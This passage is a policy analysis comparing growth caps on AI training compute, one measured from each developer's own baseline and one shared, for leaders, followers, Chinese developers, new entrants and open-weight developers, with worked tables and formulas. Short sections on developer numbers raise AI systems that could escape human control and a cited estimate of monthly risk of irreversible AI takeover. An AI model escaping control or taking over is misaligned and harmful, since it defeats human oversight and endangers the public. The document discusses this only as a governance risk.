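| Own-baseline cap of 58% | 398 | 398 |
| Shared growth cap of 58% | 398 | 796 |

Without a cap, the leader with more chips ends up about four times ahead of the leader with better methods. A cap measured from each developer's own baseline keeps the two level. Under the shared cap, the leader with better methods reaches the common limit after about a year and a half and finishes with twice the effective compute of the other. A binding cap therefore hurts a leader more if its lead comes from chips. It would also hurt the leader with better methods if it covered experiments, because developing those methods depends on them.

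SpaceXAI, with the largest known training run but not the most capable model, looks more like the first kind. Anthropic looks more like the second, although it spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure and is hardly short of chips. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's September plan, as Karpf notes. A theory of pure self-interest would predict such support only from leaders rich in methods, but the plan contained no percentage or baseline, so agreeing to it committed neither of them to particular losses.

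### The critics and Amodei's reply

Most critics have attacked pacing in general, and Amodei's plan in particular, rather than a percentage cap on compute. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but describes the plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Karpf thinks the company is already winning and that the government would require its competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, makes a similar complaint about the word "frontier", which he thinks acts as a moat around the companies already there.

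Karpf objects in more detail to the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies, as supervisors are placed inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the law requires them and backs that requirement with large fines. Karpf expects evaluators who share an office with Anthropic's staff and earn a fifth as much to eventually apply for jobs there, and so thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. The objection also applies to growth caps, because somebody has to check each leading developer's count of its own FLOP.

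Karpf also says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. That claim has become harder to maintain, because Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei proposed legislation in November and warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. His proposal doesn't settle Karpf's worry about who shapes the rules, since a leading developer can ask for a law and still ask for the version that suits it.

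Amodei says developers can slow down together "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slows down alone loses ground, but it doesn't have to if its competitors slow down too. Among growth caps, this is true only of an own-baseline cap, which limits each developer's growth relative to its own past compute. A leader under that cap keeps its compute lead and gains time, whereas the leader in the example loses its compute lead in a year and a half under a shared cap. Amodei has proposed neither cap, but a leader that took his claim literally would have to argue for the own-baseline version.

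Anthropic has also slowed down slightly on its own. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post, says the company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Investors don't seem to have expected the latest measures to cost the company much. Its shares, which had briefly fallen below their initial offer price the week before, rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced them. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the law that Amodei proposed the same day may also have affected the price.

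Some entrenchment might also be acceptable if it kept a careful company in front. Amodei argues that competitors copy safety practices more readily from the leader, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. But a percentage cap would protect whichever company had the largest training run in the baseline year, and that company might not be careful.

### Agreements between competitors

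If leading developers agreed on a growth cap among themselves, they would probably run into antitrust law, which restricts agreements that reduce competition. American courts judge many such agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, but condemn others, such as ordinary price-fixing, without that weighing. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a legal paper, suggests that a professional body's ban on its members building unsafe AI could get the more lenient treatment, provided that the standard corrected a market failure and did not directly affect prices or output. The paper does not predict that such a ban would win in court. A private deal on compute growth would be harder to defend, because it would limit how much compute each company could put into its main product.

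Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent even a temporary halt, the kind of coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. Felstead also argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that legal uncertainty may discourage milder forms of cooperation. For example, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this case and a suggestion that antitrust concerns may hinder tests on unreleased models. Congress could respond by creating safe harbours for safety work, a remedy Lawfare has discussed, perhaps modelled on the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks.

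Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Whether that suspicion is justified depends on what the exemption would allow. Companies can share test results without deciding how fast anyone grows, but an own-baseline cap that the leaders negotiated in private would look a lot like a cartel that sets quotas by past production. Even a narrow exemption for security could help the leaders stay ahead. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* complains that US companies aren't working together to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models, and a joint defence would protect the leaders' position as well as national security.

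A cap set by statute would avoid most of this, since each company would be obeying the law rather than a deal with its competitors. The leaders would then have to lobby to protect their position, and a favorable baseline for measuring growth would help them more than a few extra percentage points of allowed growth per year.

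## Fast followers and the room to catch up

The baseline matters even more to a fast follower than to a leader. A follower can use its money and chips to catch up with the leader under a shared growth cap, but they are of little use if its limit is based on its own past compute.

Anthropic was recently a fast follower. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), it had the computing power of about 209,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024, against OpenAI's 384,000. A year later Anthropic had 1.19 million and OpenAI 1.74 million, so the ratio between them had fallen from 1.8 to 1.5. If total compute had been capped at 58% growth from each company's own baseline at the end of 2024, Anthropic would have been limited to about 331,000 and the ratio would have stayed at 1.8. A shared cap would have allowed each company 609,000, and at its actual growth rate Anthropic would have caught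 up with OpenAI in about six months. Anthropic now has one of the two most capable models, which it might not have achieved if a rule had limited it to little more than half of OpenAI's compute.

### Who could outgrow 58% a year

Several companies have enough chips that matching the leader's largest training run is partly their choice. The table shows Epoch AI's median estimates of each company's chip fleet at the end of 2025 and the largest run that fleet could do in 145 days at 40% of full speed.

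| Developer | Computing power, in H100 chips | OpenAI's total as a multiple | Largest possible run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.0 | 9×10²⁷ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.1 | 8×10²⁷ |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 1.5 | 6×10²⁷ |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 1.7 | 5×10²⁷ |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 2.8 | 3×10²⁷ |

The estimates are rough (Meta's could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6 million), and no company would put every chip into one run. OpenAI, for example, used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. Still, Meta's fleet could already have handled a run of 5×10²⁷ FLOP, roughly where the frontier may be now. If a shared cap covered only the largest run, a company like Meta could catch up sooner than the catch-up formula suggests by deciding to do one larger training run.

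Meta could probably also outgrow a 58% cap on total compute. If it used all of its planned Hyperion data centre for frontier AI, that site alone would imply growth of nearly 90% a year until January 2028. At that rate, Meta would need a little over three years to catch a leader held to 58%. If it could triple its compute each year, it would need less than a year. But Meta also uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. This took about half of its compute in mid-2025, according to outside estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

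Google DeepMind could grow by 58% without its parent company buying more chips. It would need about 0.9 million more H100s' worth, and Google owned roughly 5 million at the end of 2025, although about half of that capacity goes to its cloud business. SpaceXAI's growth is less certain. It plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100s, more than twice the company's total at the end of 2025, but it has rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. A follower with room to grow may earn more by renting its chips to the leader than by using them itself.

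For large companies, 58% isn't much. The biggest cloud companies are raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and chips deliver about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so the computing power these companies can buy grows about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier growth. But its case study is Anthropic, and lenders might be less willing to fund followers without Anthropic's revenue.

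Smaller developers are much further behind. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even if a company that far behind could grow its compute 2.5-fold a year, it would need about five years to close a tenfold gap under a shared cap. The cap might help it a little by making chips cheaper to rent. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of this year's tight chip supply and the roughly 30% rise in rental prices. But if the cap covered only training, the leaders might keep renting just as many chips to serve customers.

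### Access and performance

Followers can also catch up because training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. It distinguishes an access effect, where more developers can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where every developer gets more performance for the same money. Because of the performance effect, the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first and can stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

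In their model, spending i buys b operations, and b operations produce performance p:

b = h(i) and p = f(b)

A growth cap limits the compute a developer can use for a training run. A leader at that limit can't turn cheaper chips into a larger run, so they only save it money. Efficiency gains can still raise the leader's performance (the performance effect), but only when they come from better methods.

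A follower below a shared cap still gets the full access effect, because it can use cheaper chips to train larger models until it reaches the common limit. Under an own-baseline cap, the follower soon reaches its own limit. It is then in the same position as the leader, and only better methods can bring it closer to the leader's present performance.

Even a developer whose budget never grows would benefit from a cap on the leaders. Suppose that chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold. Together, these improvements mean that a constant budget buys 3.9 times as much effective compute (operations adjusted for better methods) each year. If a leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, its effective compute grows 14-fold, and the ratio of its effective compute to the other developer's grows 3.6-fold. Under a 58% cap, the leader's effective compute grows only 4.4-fold a year, and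 the ratio grows by 13%.

This calculation assumes that better methods help large and small runs equally. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that developers who kept scaling up became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while builders of small models gained far less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, a leader under a cap would have methods it couldn't fully use, and its effective compute might grow little faster than the cap. A follower growing towards a shared limit would still gain, because it would be reaching the scale at which those methods help.

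Secrecy makes catching up harder. Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone shares in better methods, then drop the assumption because frontier developers increasingly keep theirs private. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that shared and private methods contribute about equally to efficiency gains. It also finds that methods matter most below the frontier, while compute largely determines who is at the frontier. A shared cap would remove the leader's compute advantage, so private methods would account for more of any remaining lead.

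### How fast the cost falls

How quickly a follower gains from better methods depends on how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls, and researchers dispute that rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates. Epoch AI's figure is a halving every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. A study of prices puts it at about threefold, and Amodei guessed fourfold in 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a far higher rate. It looks only at the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far, and averages the trends using subjective weights.

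These estimates don't all measure quite the same thing. A developer copying a known result can use much less compute than the first developer did, partly by training on a stronger model's outputs. MIRI's approach is closer to a follower's situation, but it relies on a few unusually efficient models and on benchmarks that followers may have trained for. Sixtyfold is probably too high for a model that has to match the leader in every area.

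The next table shows how long a follower under an own-baseline cap of 58% would need to match the leader's present model, if it used its full allowance and had access to the better methods.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Follower with a quarter of the leader's compute | Follower with a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 11 months | 19 months |
| 4-fold | 9 months | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 4 months | 6 months |

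Counting operations alone, the follower with a quarter of the leader's compute would need three years to reach the leader's current level. With methods improving at the 2.8-fold rate, it would need only 11 months. Better methods therefore make an own-baseline cap much less restrictive of what a follower can build. They don't let the follower overtake the leader, because the leader uses them too, so it stays 11 months behind for as long as the rule lasts. With no cap and both developers' compute growing fourfold a year, it would be only seven months behind, because a fourfold increase takes less time when growth is faster.

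### Meek models

A lead in compute might also matter less over time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on small, fixed budgets will eventually come close to the best ones, even if the richest companies keep raising their spending exponentially. The reason is diminishing returns. They measure performance by loss, the error a language model makes when predicting text, which falls with compute C along the curve

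L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is the error that no amount of compute can remove, A is a constant, and α is about 0.155, so a tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30% of the error above L₀.

The comparison starts with two developers who each spend $1,000. One never raises its budget, so its effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year through better chips and methods. The other also increases its spending 3.6-fold a year, which brings its growth to 14-fold. If both start with compute C₀, the difference in loss after t years is

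gap(t) = A × C₀^(−α) × (3.9^(−αt) − 14^(−αt))

At first the second term shrinks faster and the gap widens. Later both terms approach zero, and the gap closes. The gap peaks after a little over three years with these values, or after about ten years with an older estimate of the returns to scale (α = 0.057).

A 58% cap on the big spender reduces its growth from 14-fold to 4.4-fold. The largest gap is then about a seventh as big, although it comes roughly a year later. But the cap can also slow convergence, because the leader and follower both move more slowly along the flattening loss curve. If the leader always has four times the follower's compute, the difference in their loss shrinks by about 34% a year when both grow fivefold, and by about 21% a year under an own-baseline cap of 58%.

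The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models within a fixed price range had been catching up with the best models on a knowledge test. When they used model size as a stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive. Their theory also assumes that every model learns to predict the same body of human text. They are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, and much of the recent progress has come from these methods.

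Loss may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a group that includes the original team, proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions a model gets right. The paper calls such measures "meek". On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute, which is extremely slow. Time horizon, the length of tasks an AI can complete, grows too fast for the gap to close. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a follower held to a quarter of the leader's compute would have about half the leader's time horizon for as long as the cap lasted, however capable both became.

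In an example from Fogelson and colleagues, one programmer checks an AI's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes, while another wants to hand over ever longer tasks. The first will gradually stop caring which company's model to use, but the second will keep paying for the biggest. A follower can therefore tolerate an own-baseline cap if it sells to customers like the first programmer, but it needs a shared cap to compete for customers like the second.

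### Followers outside the cap's reach

A follower in a country without the rule has no limit. If the fast follower in the four-developer example is abroad and the cap applies only at home, it catches up with the leader after 1.5 years and has 1,600 units to the leader's 398 after three years. A domestic own-baseline cap would be particularly awkward in this case because it would hold back domestic followers while leaving the foreign one free to catch up.

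China is the main case, and its developers can't grow nearly that fast because they are short of chips. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two measures of how far behind they are. The first is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, and the second is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. By the first measure, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Lifland and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put that gap at about four to eight months in August 2026. For the second measure, they estimate that Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up if American ones stopped.

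The second figure is longer because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods discovered in the United States. If American developers slow down, China has less to copy. Lifland and colleagues add that US companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government, so racing ahead might let China steal more powerful ones. Slowing down while improving security could even give the United States a larger lead later.

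A growth cap would be less drastic than a halt. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and would need a year to cover that distance with nothing new to copy. Their independent pace is then about half the present American pace. By the estimate in the previous section, a 58% cap on both training and experiments would slow American progress to about a third of its present pace. Chinese developers would then catch up in nine months if they kept up the full present pace, or in three years at half that pace. The answer probably lies in between, since American companies would still be releasing models to copy. If the cap covered only the largest run, American progress would fall to about 64% of its present pace, and Chinese developers working at half pace would never catch up. These results are sensitive to the starting gap. If the gap were four months, China's independent pace would be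 about a third of the present American pace, and at that pace it wouldn't catch up even under the stricter cap.

China might do better than this. In May 2026 Amodei put it six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on key benchmarks. Epoch AI is more sceptical about how much copying helps. It guesses that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs by several times, but probably not by ten times, and notes that distilled models often do better on benchmarks than in general use. It also expects the chip shortage to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years.

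Export controls on chips can prolong the gap, but they don't stop older capabilities from spreading. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) that developers without access to better hardware could still match frontier models two to three years later if better methods remained widely available. A domestic cap would therefore be useful only for a limited time. Lifland and colleagues think it could gain at most a year or so without China's cooperation, and they want the United States to speed up again if China is about to take the lead.

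### More developers at the dangerous level

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI would rather have one company at the frontier than five. Once an AI can help design a biological weapon or escape human control, each additional developer is another chance for something to go wrong and another party that has to agree to stop. Pilz and colleagues expect a coordinated pause to work only while few developers have the dangerous capability. A shared cap lets followers catch up, so it seems to increase the number of developers with that capability and make a pause more difficult.

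The reply is that the dangerous level itself arrives later. Suppose it takes 398 units of training compute. With the same four developers as before, each able to grow fourfold a year, the times to reach it are:

| Rule | Leader | Fast follower | Open-weight developer | New entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 2.7 years | 4.3 years |
| Shared growth cap of 58% | 3.0 years | 3.0 years | 3.0 years | 4.3 years |
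| Own-baseline cap of 58% | 3.0 years | 6.0 years | 8.0 years | 13.0 years |

The shared cap doesn't bring any developer to the dangerous level sooner, so at any given date no more developers have reached it than would have without a rule. None reach it in the first three years. The objection is therefore wrong about the number of developers, unless the cap makes chips cheap enough for followers to grow faster than they otherwise could.

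It is right about timing, though, because three developers reach the dangerous capability together under the shared cap, while without a cap the leader has it alone for a year. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when only large developers have such models a "governance window", in which rules can be targeted and trusted organisations can learn to handle the models safely. They suggest that a safe organisation could lengthen this period by investing faster, which is the opposite of a cap. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a leader could use the most advanced models to find and repair security flaws before others use weaker models to exploit them. They doubt this approach would work against biological weapons, where attack may be much easier than defence.

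The number of developers can matter a great deal once AI systems are dangerous. Lifland and colleagues describe a case in which three frontier companies each run about a 1% risk per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. If those risks are independent, the total risk over 17 months is about 40%, compared with about 64% for six companies. However, two extra years of safety research might cut the monthly risk by more than half, which would outweigh the doubling in the number of companies. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a larger group could also be protective if many well-behaved systems can defend against a bad one. This is little reassurance to anyone who thinks a single uncontrolled system would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

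The shared cap therefore replaces a year in which only one company has the capability with two more years in which nobody does. This looks better if governments and researchers use the extra time, since it is easier to prepare for a danger before it exists than after one company has it. It looks worse if the leader is unusually careful and would have spent its year alone making the technology safe. An own-baseline cap creates the same delay but then gives the leader three years alone with the capability, whether or not it is careful, at least among developers who obey the cap.

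## New entrants with no past compute

Under an own-baseline cap, a developer that has never trained a model would never be allowed to train one, because 58% of zero is zero. Legislators are unlikely to want that, so an own-baseline cap needs a separate rule for newcomers, and that rule would determine how much compute they can use. A shared growth cap needs no such rule, because its limit is the same for new and established companies.

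An entrant with a tiny baseline is barely better off than one with none. The entrant in the four-developer example starts with 1 unit of compute and, growing at 58% a year, needs ten years to reach the 100 units the leader had at the start. By then the leader can have 10,000 units.

### Exemptions and starting allowances

The simplest remedy is to exempt small training runs. Suppose any developer may use up to a tenth of the leader's current compute, and the own-baseline cap applies only above that. If x is the exempt share and M(t) is the leader's largest run in year t, each developer's limit is the larger of two amounts:

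Cᵢ(t) ≤ max(Cᵢ(0) × (1 + g)^t, x × M(t))

The entrant grows fourfold a year and reaches the top of the exempt range after about 2.5 years, when it has 31 units to the leader's 315. The exemption ends there, just as the entrant starts to matter as a competitor. Both companies then grow by 58% a year, so the entrant stays at a tenth of the leader's compute for as long as the rule lasts. A tenfold increase takes five years at that rate, so the entrant always trains at the scale the leader reached five years earlier.

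A higher exempt share makes the trap milder:

| Exempt share of the leader's compute | Entrant reaches it after | Permanent lag in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 25% | 3.5 years | 3.0 years |
| 50% | 4.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 100% | 5.0 years | none |

The rule becomes a shared growth cap if the exemption is set at 100%, and a cap based on each developer's own baseline if it is set at 0%. Legislators who argue over the size of the exemption are therefore arguing over which of these caps they want.

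An exemption fixed in FLOP helps new entrants less over time. If it stays at 10 units, the entrant reaches it after 1.7 years and ends up with less than 5% of the leader's compute. A company that enters five years after the rule takes effect can have at most 1%.

A starting allowance treats a newcomer as if it had past compute, say 25 units. If only newcomers get it, the open-weight developer in the example, with a real baseline of 10, would gain by closing and reopening under another name. The allowance therefore has to be a minimum for everyone. If it also rises by 58% a year, it has the same effect as a 25% exemption, and newcomers get stuck at a quarter of the leader's compute.

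A regulator could also reserve some compute for newcomers, as some emissions trading systems do with allowances. This requires a limit on the industry's total compute, from which the reserve would be taken. In the example, the four own-baseline limits add up to 541 units after three years, so a 5% reserve would be 27 units. One newcomer with the whole reserve would have about 7% of the leader's compute. Five newcomers sharing it equally would have 1.4% each, and they couldn't combine their shares into one large run without becoming one developer. A reserve would work best if the regulator gave it all to one newcomer, but that would give the regulator a lot of power.

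### Buying a past

Tradable allowances would let a newcomer buy the allowance it lacks. They would also turn past compute into property, because a company that trained a large model before the rule began would own allowances that later companies need and can't create themselves.

The owners may not want to sell. Suppose a leader earns $10 billion a year without the newcomer and $6 billion with it, while the newcomer would earn $3 billion. The newcomer can offer at most $3 billion a year, but the leader would want at least $4 billion. Competition usually lowers the industry's total profit, so an incumbent often gains more by keeping a rival out than the rival would gain by entering. The argument is weaker when there are several owners, because each seller bears only part of the lost profit. A follower whose own models sell badly might be willing to sell.

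The closest existing parallel to renting an allowance is SpaceX's deal to rent computing capacity to Anthropic. According to SpaceX's share-offering document, quoted in Willison (2026), the payments run until May 2029 while SpaceX trains its own Grok 5 at one of the same sites. So companies do sell to direct competitors, but either side can end this deal with 90 days' notice. A newcomer that rented its allowance on those terms could lose it in the middle of a 145-day training run. Newcomers could also be outbid. SpaceX has a deal with a start-up, Reflection AI, for $150 million a month, according to Epoch AI, but Anthropic pays more than eight times as much. If allowances went to the highest bidders, the leaders would probably end up with most of them. Unlike chips, allowances would be in fixed supply, so a high price wouldn't lead anyone to produce more.

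Trading could also defeat the cap. In the first year, a leader that bought everyone else's allowance could grow from 100 units to 216, even though the rule was meant to hold it to 158. A tradable system would need a second limit on any single run, which would be a shared growth cap.

Banning trade in allowances wouldn't remove the problem, because companies can buy each other. If a developer lost its baseline whenever it changed hands, xAI, the developer of Grok, would have lost its right to train large models when SpaceX acquired it. If the baseline survives a sale, a failing developer is worth buying for its baseline alone, and a leader might buy it just to keep the allowance away from a newcomer. Merger review could block some of these purchases, but the newcomer would still have to find a seller.

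### What the rules would have done to xAI

xAI is a good test because it started in 2023 and had the largest known training run less than two years later. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of Epoch AI's estimates, puts Grok-1, of November 2023, at 2.9×10²⁴ FLOP. By Epoch AI's figures, Grok-2 used 3.0×10²⁵ in August 2024 and Grok-3 used 4.6×10²⁶ in February 2025. That is a 160-fold increase in 15 months. xAI trained Grok-2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. It then built its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, from scratch in 122 days, as Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, report.

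Suppose a 58% cap had started at the end of 2023. The largest known run was then Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at roughly 5×10²⁵ FLOP. If the leader had always used its full allowance, xAI's limits would have been:

| Rule | Limit in August 2024 (FLOP) | Grok-2 allowed? | Limit in February 2025 (FLOP) | Grok-3 allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-baseline cap | 3.9×10²⁴ | No | 4.9×10²⁴ | No |
| The same, with a 10% exemption | 6.7×10²⁴ | No | 8.4×10²⁴ | No |
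| The same, with a 50% exemption | 3.3×10²⁵ | Yes | 4.2×10²⁵ | No |
| Shared growth cap | 6.7×10²⁵ | Yes | 8.4×10²⁵ | No |

Under a cap based only on each company's own past compute, xAI would have had to wait until about 2029 to train Grok-2 and 2035 to train Grok-3. With a baseline in 2022, before the company existed, it could have trained neither. If allowances were tradable, xAI might have been able to train Grok-2, but it would have had to buy nearly 40% of the leader's allowance. Training Grok-3 would have required more than five times the leader's allowance.

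The estimate for Gemini is speculative. If the true figure was half as large, the shared cap would still have allowed Grok-2, but barely, and the 50% exemption would not have allowed it.

No rule in the table allows Grok-3. The own-baseline cap keeps xAI far from the frontier, while the shared cap lets it reach the frontier but not jump far ahead. Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the kind of leap a growth cap is meant to prevent any company from making.

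If an own-baseline cap had taken effect in February 2025 instead of November 2023, xAI's allowance would have started 160 times higher. xAI would have had the largest allowance instead of one of the smallest, and it would have kept that advantage over OpenAI and Google for as long as the rule lasted.

### A start-up from 2025

Thinking Machines Lab shows what a cap would mean for a newcomer now. OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and others founded it in February 2025, according to Contrary Research. In July 2026, the company announced Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion for each token, and was trained on about 45 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters, its training took about 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 1/45 of Grok 4's training compute.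 According to Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026), the company admits that Inkling isn't the best model available. It is aiming the model at businesses that want to adapt one to their own needs.

If the baseline year is 2025, the company's allowance might well be zero. If it is 2026, the company would need a little over eight years to reach the size of Grok 4.

The company actually plans to grow much faster. NVIDIA has invested in it and agreed to a partnership that will give it at least one gigawatt of new chips, starting in early 2027. Colossus 2 uses slightly less than a gigawatt and has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s. If the new chips only matched that, they could do nearly 6×10²⁷ FLOP in a 145-day run, about 500 times as much as Inkling took. The company will need many of the chips for customers and experiments, but even a tenth of them could do 50 times as much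 as Inkling took, while an own-baseline cap would allow 1.58 times.

### Money, chips and staff

Entry is already expensive. A reader commenting on *Capital and Industry*, an essay on investing in AI, estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $45 billion and takes one to two years to build, and concludes that this "locks out almost all potential entrants". A five-gigawatt campus would cost about $200 billion. The $45 billion figure looks slightly high. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site's first 946 megawatts cost $35.8 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt.

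But a newcomer can rent compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run cost about $490 million, assuming each H100 rents for around $2 an hour. Thinking Machines Lab raised around $2 billion in its first large funding round, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab announce long-term AI partnership*. That would pay for four such runs, or for less than a twentieth of a campus. A developer also has to pay for experiments, failed runs and staff.

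*Capital and Industry* argued in 2025 that the contenders were already set and that no new source of capital was likely to back another. Nvidia has since agreed to invest in Thinking Machines Lab, and The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion. This is some evidence against the essay's claim, though Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026) notes that Nvidia didn't disclose its terms, so it isn't clear who will pay for the gigawatt of chips. The company is also unusual among newcomers because it has a famous founder, and most start-ups couldn't get such a deal.

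Hiring is a separate obstacle for new entrants. A compute cap wouldn't make top researchers cheaper, and it might make them more expensive, because leading labs that can't spend their money on larger runs have more reason to spend it on people who find better methods.

### When the cap is what keeps a newcomer out

A cap keeps a newcomer out only if the newcomer could otherwise afford a larger run. Grok 4's cost works out at about 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, which gives a rough price for each limit. Suppose the frontier is now 5×10²⁷ FLOP, the extrapolation from Grok 4. A year into a 58% cap, a developer with Inkling as its baseline would face these limits:

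| Rule | Largest permitted run (FLOP) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Own-baseline cap | 1.8×10²⁵ | $17 million |
| The same, with a 10% exemption | 7.9×10²⁶ | $780 million |
| Shared growth cap | 7.9×10²⁷ | $7.8 billion |

Under the own-baseline cap, almost any serious start-up would use up its compute allowance long before it ran out of money. Thinking Machines Lab would be allowed to spend less than 1% of its first $2 billion on its next big run. With the 10% exemption, the cap would restrict only the richest newcomers, which are also the only ones with a chance of challenging the leaders. Under the shared cap, the obstacle would nearly always be a lack of money. These prices are rough because chips have improved and rental prices have risen since Grok 4, but the differences between the rows are far larger than the likely error.

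A shared cap could make entry easier. The comment under *Capital and Industry* argues that a new method won't save a small company, because incumbents will copy it and apply it at a larger scale before the newcomer can build a comparable campus. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, it will grow 5 to 25 times during the one to two years a newcomer takes to build. Under a 58% shared cap, it would grow only 1.6 to 2.5 times, and incumbents couldn't respond to a new method with a run above the common limit. Incumbents would still have their customers, and a newcomer with none would be at a disadvantage if the law also required developers to reserve a minimum share of compute for customer use.

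An own-baseline cap would probably deter investors too. They put billions into companies with no products because a few of them might reach the frontier. If the law rules that out, a start-up may fail to raise even the amount it is still allowed to spend. It will then look as though a lack of capital, rather than the cap, kept it out.

Newcomers also have little reason to support such a rule. In the discussion under *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, one side pointed out that nuclear non-proliferation had worked even though it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. The other side replied that those powers could threaten everyone else with embargo or invasion, and that several countries outside the treaty built nuclear weapons anyway. A government can enforce a cap on companies within its borders without such threats, but it can't easily stop a founder who has no allowance at home from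 starting the company in a country without a cap.

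## Open-weight developers

A founder with no compute allowance can still download an open-weight model, so a cap on open-weight developers' growth affects everyone who builds on their work. The choice of baseline matters to these developers much as it does to other followers. Unlike closed developers, they also pose two problems for a regulator: other people keep training their models after release, and nobody can recall a published model.

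### The current gap

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

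In cybersecurity, open-weight models trail the best closed models by six to seven months, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The leading open-weight model in this area, GLM-5.3 from Zhipu AI (Z.ai), scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, between two OpenAI models from March and April. The best closed models scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

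Other tests give different results. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer gap may be closer to what a customer with unusual tasks would notice.

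### Months, capability and compute

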